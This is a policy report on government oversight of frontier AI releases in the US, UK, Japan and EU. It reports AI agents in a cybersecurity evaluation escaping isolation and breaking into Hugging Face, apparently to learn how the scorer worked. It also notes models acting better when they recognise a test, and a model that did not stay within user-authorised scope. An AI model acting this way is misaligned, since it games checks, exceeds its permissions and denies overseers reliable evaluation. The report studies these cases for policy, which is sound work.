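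Officials' dependence on the company for information is harder to fix, because they need to know something about a model before they know to ask for more. Under the federal bill, they could demand a developer's code, training data and weights, which is far more than any state can demand. But they would have to know which company to ask, and they would have little reason to ask one that uses its model only internally. New York's registration requirement partly solves this problem. Through it, the state learns which companies are developing frontier models, but not which models they have or what those models can do.

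The text of the laws shows what a company could keep secret, but not whether any company has abused the gaps. Companies also have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since evaluation methods and unreleased models are valuable trade secrets. Kwon and Casper answer that regulators in nuclear power, banking and pharmaceuticals already handle such secrets. American nuclear plants, for example, have on-site government inspectors with access to monitoring data as it comes in.

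### The Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation as agents, meaning systems that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and then moved to contain them.

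METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

A rule that applied only from release onward could not have covered this, because the harm came before any release decision. A rule that applied only once internal use became "extensive" might not have covered it either, since a company can reasonably say that testing a model is different from using it.

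Incident reporting under California's SB 53, which was already in force, doesn't depend on release, but the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if the result is death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company, with no reported injuries, doesn't obviously meet any of these tests. The remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents did that. If they did, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it, or until about 4 August, to tell the state. The 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE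 Act would have run out on 23 July if the act had been in force.

If the model was above the threshold in Biden's reporting system, Commerce would probably have heard about its training months earlier under that system and could have asked for any cyber test results OpenAI had. If officials had known that the model was about to go through security tests, they could at least have asked how the company planned to contain it.

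OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents were responsible for the attack, and no reporting duty could have made it report the attack before then. The victim had told the public four days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Hawley, one of the federal bill's sponsors, opened an inquiry in September, about two months after the attack.

Kwon and Casper discuss several ways to bring internal systems under the rules sooner. A law could apply once a model does work the company relies on, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. These conditions track the risk fairly well, but the regulator would still depend on the company to report that it had met them. The law could instead apply once the total computation spent running a model passed a set limit. That would be easier to check, but it would sometimes catch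 harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Either approach could cover a model that is still being tested if the law said so explicitly.

They also suggest that companies keep auditable logs of changes to their models, evaluations and incidents, and that regulators inspect them periodically. For an incident like the one in July, this would probably help more than another quarterly summary, because an inspector might notice a weakness that the company had missed. It would also cost more, since the government would need people who could understand the logs, and most of them already work for the developers.

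## Testing a model before release

Government testing of unreleased models grew out of the AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Those attending included US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology. Guests from industry included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta.

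Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU. They committed to "identifying AI safety risks of shared concern" and "building respective risk-based policies". In practice, "respective" means that each country writes its own policy at its own pace. The signatories also agreed that developers have a strong responsibility to test their systems for safety, but the Declaration does not require any government or company to test anything.

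On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading AI developers agreed that states should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The governments included the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. The developers included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Sunak had complained that AI companies were marking their own homework, and the agreement was his response. It was not legally binding, and it did not specify how early a company would hand over a model, how long officials could keep it, or what would happen if the test results were bad.

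### Early trouble over access

On the same day, Sunak launched the institute that is now UK AISI. It could hire researchers and write tests immediately, but it had to ask companies for their models. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not let the institute test a model before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

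Testing a model before release is difficult partly because developers often keep changing it until shortly before launch. Testers therefore get either an early version that may differ from the product or a nearly finished one with little time left.

Anthropic's Jack Clark said that Britain's AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). By February 2026, AISI had access agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. It still has no legal power to compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

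### How a government test works

The developer usually gives officials a private connection to the model and keeps the weights on its own computers. The version they test may differ from the one the public later gets. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on general sale in November 2026, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

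To test a model thoroughly, testers need it both with and without its safeguards. They can look for jailbreaks in the version with safeguards, as they did with Fable 5, and use the version without them to measure what the model would do for someone who had found a jailbreak or stolen the weights. Testers depend on the developer for the second version because ordinary customers can't turn safeguards off.

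Some tests consist of exam questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry techniques that could be used for good or ill. The company Scale AI developed it with the American testing centre. Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model identified a question as dual-use, it usually answered. The models were also no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, which surprised the researchers. Scale keeps the questions private because models can learn the answers to a widely distributed test. A question set like this is easy to rerun on the next model, but it doesn't measure access to materials or practical skill, both of which are also needed to make a chemical weapon.

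Other tests give the model a long task and let it work alone, which makes them harder to grade. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking might pass an agent that made a huge mistake along the way, so someone has to review every step.

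Long tasks also take up much of the available time. In one AISI test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours per successful run, so twelve such runs in sequence would take about three weeks. Testers can run several copies at once, but they can't speed up preparation that way, and AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing that test. A month with a new model is probably long enough to run existing tests but too short to build one for an unexpected ability.

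The public usually learns the results after the release, if at all. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024 and published their report on 18 December, about two weeks after the full version went on sale. o1 solved 45% of the 40 cybersecurity challenges set by the American institute, against 35% for the best earlier model in the comparison. AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra also came out about two weeks after release, although AISI had shown the findings to the prime minister a little earlier.

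### Two simulated break-ins

AISI's most striking results come from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the network as small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

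Ten attempts is a small sample. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a result of three out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A complete failure can be even more misleading. The chance that a model with success rate p fails n attempts in a row is:

(1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at an attack a quarter of the time has a 0.75^10, or about 5.6%, chance of failing ten times in a row. Roughly one in eighteen tests of ten attempts each would therefore suggest that the model can't carry out the attack at all. A one-in-four success rate would be good enough for an attacker with time to try again.

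AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. This time nobody planted a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests of three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. Each model started without a login and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

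Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. These results are much less ambiguous than three out of ten. By the same calculation, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 73% under those conditions.

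Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The press highlighted a faster run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A small criminal group could afford even the $429. Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, said his team had expected the range to last much longer, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

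### What the tests leave open

Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company's network. It had automated protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intruder. AISI had turned off a standard Windows defence that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Mathur reports that AISI will correct this and test future models from both outside and inside the network.

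AISI tested the models with a limited budget and no human help. More money, better software around the model or guidance from an experienced hacker could each have improved the results. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI therefore regards these results as a minimum. That seems right for the network AISI used. It is less clear for a company with an alert security team, because AISI didn't test whether the models could avoid one. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expressed the same reservation, though he also noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

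A cyber test of this kind doesn't show whether the same model can help someone make a pathogen, or how it will behave in tasks that don't involve a cyberattack. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British evaluation firm, reported that some models could recognise a test and misbehaved less when they did. A model that behaves well in a short test may therefore be safe, or may only have recognised the test.

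AISI warned in a letter to the prime minister that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Tests before release are much better at proving that a model has a dangerous ability than at proving that it doesn't.

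### Whether a test has held up a release

Government tests have changed the safeguards on some models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before deployment. The Economist reported in February 2026 that AISI had found several serious weaknesses in one model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and that these weaknesses were gone by the time the model launched.

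No government test is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite AISI's alarming test result, though with tighter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and an additional security review for customers who want wider access. The company may have chosen those measures because of what AISI found, but it hasn't said so. Around the same time, Polish Express' *Burnham apeluje o globalne działania dotyczące AI. Sytuacja jest alarmująca* reported that Anthropic was delaying its next model for safety checks, but did not attribute the delay to any government test.

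A developer could postpone a launch by a week to fix something and never mention it. Outsiders would see a smooth release, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that tests never cause delays. The lack of cases does make the testing harder to evaluate. Others can examine a regulator's decision to refuse a product, but a tester who persuades a company in private leaves very little to examine.

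Test results can be useful even if the release goes ahead. After Zero Energy, the NCSC urged British organisations to revisit their assessments of cyber risk, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. This advice would have helped defenders more if it had come before the model went on sale.

### The American agreements

The United States announced its own institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Jackson notes that these were memorandums of understanding without legal force. The American institute also planned to work with its British counterpart on the feedback it gave the companies. The Congressional Research Service observes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about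 the tests and left out other frontier developers.

The centre, by then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, so all five companies that Tom's Hardware counted as major American frontier developers had agreed to testing. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations is a poor measure of the work involved, because one evaluation might be a set of questions and another a simulated attack that takes weeks.

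The American centre is small for this job. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. In October, the British government had announced a further £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American centre had also lost two directors in a few months, one within days of being hired, and had no permanent head. Members of Congress had begun to ask why it had stopped publishing its evaluations.

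Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer ties to the president might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, and without published results, outsiders could not tell whether the findings had been changed.

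### The 2026 order and its framework

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 added a second route for testing, led by the security agencies. Under the Federal Register text, developers can give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The access period therefore ends at the first limited release, which may come well before the public one. Thirty days is the maximum, so a company that offers three days is still within the terms. Officials can then help choose the partners who get the model early.

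The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing the scheme. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role. The order does not require developers to wait for the result or to fix any problems officials find.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official said the framework met its August deadline. The White House did not say when companies would begin to use it, Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had used it on the models that OpenAI and Anthropic launched in September.

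Some critics think the scheme leads toward licensing, despite the order's explicit denial. The order invites companies to show officials each powerful new model and to consult them on its first users. A company can decline, but the same government took two of Anthropic's models offline in June with an export-control directive, so the company would be rash to assume that refusing has no consequences. If every major developer reasons this way, officials get something close to a power of approval without a statute, published criteria or a right of appeal. Conner's description of a de facto licensing system reflects much the same worry.

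The opposite complaint is that the scheme is too weak. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss dangers if a major developer stays out or the review is too short to find them. Another gap is that it covers only cyber capabilities. In comments to the Associated Press, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing plays if the administration also encourages companies to test themselves or hire their own evaluators.

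These complaints are compatible. Officials who can't require a test can still put pressure on a company that depends on their goodwill, without explaining why. A cautious developer may then face something very like a licence, while a reckless one can skip the test. Bills in Congress to make testing compulsory would stop developers from skipping tests, but they would help with the unexplained pressure only if they also specified what officials may ask for and what counts as a pass.

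### Washington and the British testers

In September 2026, AISI lost early access to some of the most important new models. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from it. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with the British until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official, who explained that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

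AISI had typically tested models before their public release, so it is unclear how long that policy had existed. It is also unclear whether the policy explains the case of Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision to the American request. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

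Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, lobbied for a change. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, and Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would again test models before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presents this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, but they measure the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption probably lasted longer, since the request came before Politico learned of it.

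AISI could presumably use the new models after launch like any other customer, but only with their safeguards on and too late to suggest changes before the public had access. Neither company delayed its launch for a British test, which suggests that they regarded the test as useful but optional.

Testing by consent had worked reasonably well until then because the companies gained from it. AISI's expert staff find flaws before criminals or journalists do, and a company can cite the test as evidence that it takes safety seriously. The dispute showed that AISI also needs the consent of the developer's home government, which can change its mind for reasons unrelated to safety. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the new arrangement was, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

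In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said the government would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal requirements, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. It had not done so by September 2026, when Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), was prompted partly by the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of November, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

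A British law would strengthen AISI's position with the companies. Parliament could forbid the sale of untested frontier models in Britain, and most developers would rather accept testing than lose the market. But the law would not settle a disagreement with Washington. If the US government pressed an American company to keep a model from AISI, the company would probably delay the British launch, and AISI would still be unable to test the model.

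## Relying on company commitments and voluntary codes

Japan has even less leverage over frontier developers than Britain does. None of the leading developers is Japanese, and Japanese law gives officials no power to block a model's release. The government has therefore tried to agree on good practice with other countries and get developers to follow it voluntarily. It stayed with this approach until late 2026, when it began drafting penalties.

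### The Hiroshima code

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, set up the Hiroshima AI Process at their May 2023 summit, when Japan held the chair. On 30 October they announced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers, according to the National Law Review. G7 ministers endorsed the whole package on 1 December. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe it as the first policy package of its kind that G7 leaders had agreed on.

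The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions. Under the first, developers should combine internal testing with independent external testing at several checkpoints, "in particular before deployment and placement on the market". The tests should check whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, has offensive cyber skills, or can copy itself or train other models. Developers should fix the problems they find and keep records. For each significant new release, they should also publish a report that includes the results of red-teaming done to assess whether the system was fit to leave development.

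A clause in the code's introduction goes further, stating that organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI systems in ways that facilitate terrorism, promote criminal misuse or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights. Taken literally, this prohibits releasing dangerous models. But the code doesn't define a substantial risk or appoint anyone to judge one, so each developer decides whether its own model is acceptable. The code also lets governments implement the actions it recommends in their own ways, and companies did not sign it, though they had signed promises to the White House a few months earlier.

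The G7 promised to develop monitoring tools with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The resulting reporting framework opened in February 2025. A company fills in a long questionnaire about how it finds and manages risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The OECD's *How Are AI Developers Managing Risks?* (2025) analysed the first 20 submissions, which included those from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and SoftBank, but none from Meta or xAI.

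The public reports make companies easier to compare, and a false answer could embarrass the company that gave it. But the companies describe their own practices, and no outside auditor checks the answers. The questionnaire also covers general practice, so a government learns little from it about the particular model a company plans to release next month.

### Japan's light law

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. Most of the Act's articles concern research, computing facilities, education and a national AI plan, according to the official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). The Act does not mention frontier models, and releasing a model triggers no duty under it.

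Article 7 requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. Universities and other research institutes need only "endeavor" to cooperate, so the drafters evidently intended a stronger duty for businesses. Article 13 tells the government to write guidelines in line with international norms, so the Hiroshima code can influence domestic policy. Under Article 16, the government collects information on AI, analyses cases where wrongful or inappropriate use has infringed people's rights, and then gives guidance and advice.

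The Act contains no fines, even for a business that ignores its duty to cooperate. Prabhakar and colleagues count public disclosure among the government's tools, presumably because Article 16 also allows "other necessary measures". Officials could then name a company that had behaved badly, which might worry one with many Japanese customers. But they could do so only after the harm, because the article's power to analyse cases covers cases in which someone's rights have already been infringed.

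Japan's government deliberately kept strict rules and penalties out of the AI Promotion Act because they might discourage investment and experiments, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*. Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), in *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), says that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many of its people are uneasy about the technology. The government aimed to promote innovation and address risks together, and to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. The Cabinet Office presents the Act as a supplement to criminal law and industry-specific laws, which still apply when someone uses AI to break them.

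This argument works well for a Japanese hospital or manufacturer hesitating over whether to use AI, but it is weaker for frontier models. Industry-specific laws mostly apply when someone uses a model, after an American company has already decided to release it.

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024. The institute writes guides to evaluation and red-teaming and works with its foreign counterparts, but it can't require a developer to hand over a model. The Cabinet Office's discussion paper *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (April 2026) covered strengthening the institute, among other topics. By then, a working group had met three times on the subject.

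### Why Japan is adding penalties

By June 2026 Japan's government was already revising its six-month-old national AI plan. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reports that the draft responded to the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks, with models such as Claude Mythos in mind. The draft still relied on cooperation with foreign agencies and developers.

The American order against Anthropic that month showed how dependent Japan was on American AI models. In an interview with Takenaka Harukata, *Japan Shifts to Proactive Cyberdefense*, the ruling-party politician Taira Masaaki compared the order to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. He said that countries that import oil have reserves for a few months, but if Washington orders a model offline, "access stops immediately". He still thought Japanese companies had almost no chance of beating the largest foreign models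 directly, and preferred investment in AI for robots and specialised fields such as medicine.

In October the government set up a working group to review the law. *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises the minutes of the group's first meeting. Members said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some cases but not others, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. One asked whether officials could demand a report when harm was feared but had not occurred. Another pointed out that no rules covered the development and testing of a model, because the industry laws regulate its use.

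Members worried partly about overregulation, since companies might hold back if they couldn't tell whether the rules covered them, and a law Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese firms. Members also raised the problem of open-weight models whose developer nobody can identify. At the second meeting, in November, the group heard from NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, and from three American developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

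Nippon.com's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that a government panel presented an outline of the new bill on 27 November. According to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA* (2026), which draws on Japanese and other press reports, the outline acknowledges that some providers had not cooperated with government investigations. That is a direct failure of the duty in Article 7, and it appeared in little more than a year.

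The new duties would cover only high-performance services that could cause widespread harm and have enough users in Japan to pose a risk there. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and tell the government when they find serious harm or a concrete risk of it. Officials would first recommend a correction, and could issue an order if a company ignored the recommendation without good reason. Only defying an order or a demand for information would bring a penalty. Nikkei put the maximum fine at 100 million yen, or about $627,000, but the official text gives no figure.

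A fine of that size would hardly trouble OpenAI or Google. A formal order might trouble them more, since banks and government departments would be reluctant to buy from a company openly defying one. The bill, which the government expects to submit in 2027, would still let companies release systems without prior approval. Cooperation would generally remain voluntary, with compulsion for companies that refuse.

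### Promising not to release

The Hiroshima code left developers to decide what was too dangerous. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments persuaded companies to promise at least to make that decision in advance and in writing. Sixteen companies signed these Frontier AI Safety Commitments at first, and four joined later. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai.

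Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it would keep risks below them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Companies were to publish frameworks with these details before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Under a typical framework, the company chooses a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it before release. If the model has the ability, or if the company can't rule it out, the framework calls for stronger safeguards. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for such weapons, so it released the model with additional classifiers and tighter security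 for the weights.

In that case the threshold was a condition of release, but it would have stopped the release only if Anthropic had judged its own safeguards inadequate. Anthropic had also written the threshold and run the decisive tests, as every company does under the Seoul commitments. Governments can advise companies, but the commitments give them no power to block a release.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it has no legal force.

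Unlike the accord, which covers how a company supervises itself, the Seoul commitments cover which models it may release. An outside auditor could help with them too, by checking whether a company ran the tests it said it ran. Whether this helps would depend on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether anyone outside the company reads the findings.

### Whether companies keep their promises

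In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including internal and external testing, protection of model weights, and public reports on what their models could do. The most systematic evidence on whether they complied comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met.

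Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vaguely worded promises. It is hard to say, for example, what would count as breaking a promise to advance privacy.

| Company | Share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
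| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The sixteen companies scored 53% on average. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. The lower one must be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 20.8%.

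Some scores overstate how well the companies did. Many scored well on labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce either. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Results were poor on the indicators most closely related to release decisions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for all the risks named in the commitments, and only they had arranged to share non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the American testing institute.

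The method can also be unfair to companies. They had promised to publish only some of this information, and a firm with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. A zero therefore means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, not necessarily that the company broke its promise. The study also can't show what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. It does show that outsiders could not verify about half of what the companies had promised the White House. Wang and colleagues blame this partly on the White House, which created no way to monitor the promises.

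*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve of the safety frameworks that companies wrote after Seoul against 65 criteria from industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company had put a number on the risk it was willing to accept or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

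Both were close to what the companies had promised in Seoul, and both are ordinary steps elsewhere. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any particular danger. A company that leaves this until its model is finished will be judging the risk under commercial pressure to release it.

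The Future of Life Institute graded eight developers in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, and the highest grade, given to Anthropic and OpenAI, was a C+. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI and has a strong view about how cautious companies should be, so its grades deserve some scepticism. But Stelling and colleagues found much the same weakness with a different method.

These studies mainly assess companies' written frameworks. A company could ignore an excellent framework or be more cautious than a poor one requires. Two decisions in 2026 are better evidence of how much written promises matter.

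### Two decisions in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

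A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, the world gets the same dangerous models a few months later from people who may be less careful. But a promise to pause is most useful when companies are competing closely, since a company with a comfortable lead could wait even without a promise. With several developers close together, the new condition would rarely be met.

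Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies with the best scores in these studies, both reserved the right to do less if their rivals did less. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 already allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. No single company can fix this problem by writing a better policy, but a government could by imposing the same minimum on all developers.

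California's SB 53 makes company commitments partly enforceable, since the state can seek a penalty from a large developer that does not follow its published framework. But the developer may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the change, so the state can't punish it for replacing a commitment with a weaker one.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in September OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, and no government is known to have ordered it to.

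OpenAI's own tests led it to cancel the launch, which no government test is publicly known to have done. OpenAI could act quickly because it had the model, the test results and the authority to cancel. It also decided when the problem was solved, and it began selling the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI made the decision under some outside pressure. A Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in had begun earlier in September, and another incident with a newly released model could have led to much harsher rules. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because few businesses want an agent that does things they haven't authorised. A company has less commercial reason to hold back a model that works well for its customers but would also help someone else make a weapon.

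## Setting legal conditions for the European market

The European Union's AI Act turns much of what developers promised in Seoul into legal duties, and the European Commission can fine companies that neglect them. Developers can still choose when to release a model without anyone's approval, but they take on these duties if they decide to supply the European market.

### The duties and the powers behind them

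Article 53 covers every general-purpose model on the EU market. The provider has to document how it trained and tested the model, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation unless the model presents systemic risk, as the news site Arab48 (2026) explains.

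The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and a provider whose model meets the condition must notify the Commission under Article 52. The text, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 52 Procedure*, allows two weeks from the moment the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". A provider usually knows before training starts that its model will meet the condition. If the provider fails to notify the Commission and the Commission finds out anyway, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk.

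Article 55 adds four duties for providers of these models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including any that come from the model's development. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks. The article doesn't define an unacceptable level of risk.

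The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these don't settle whether a provider is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model and request access, including to source code. Before an evaluation, it must consult a board of member states. A panel of 60 independent experts, described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, can prompt such an investigation by sending the office a formal alert.

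AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* empowers the Commission to "request" that a provider reduce a risk, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a systemic risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, a recall, which is the harsher measure, need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect the evidence for a recall to be at least as good.

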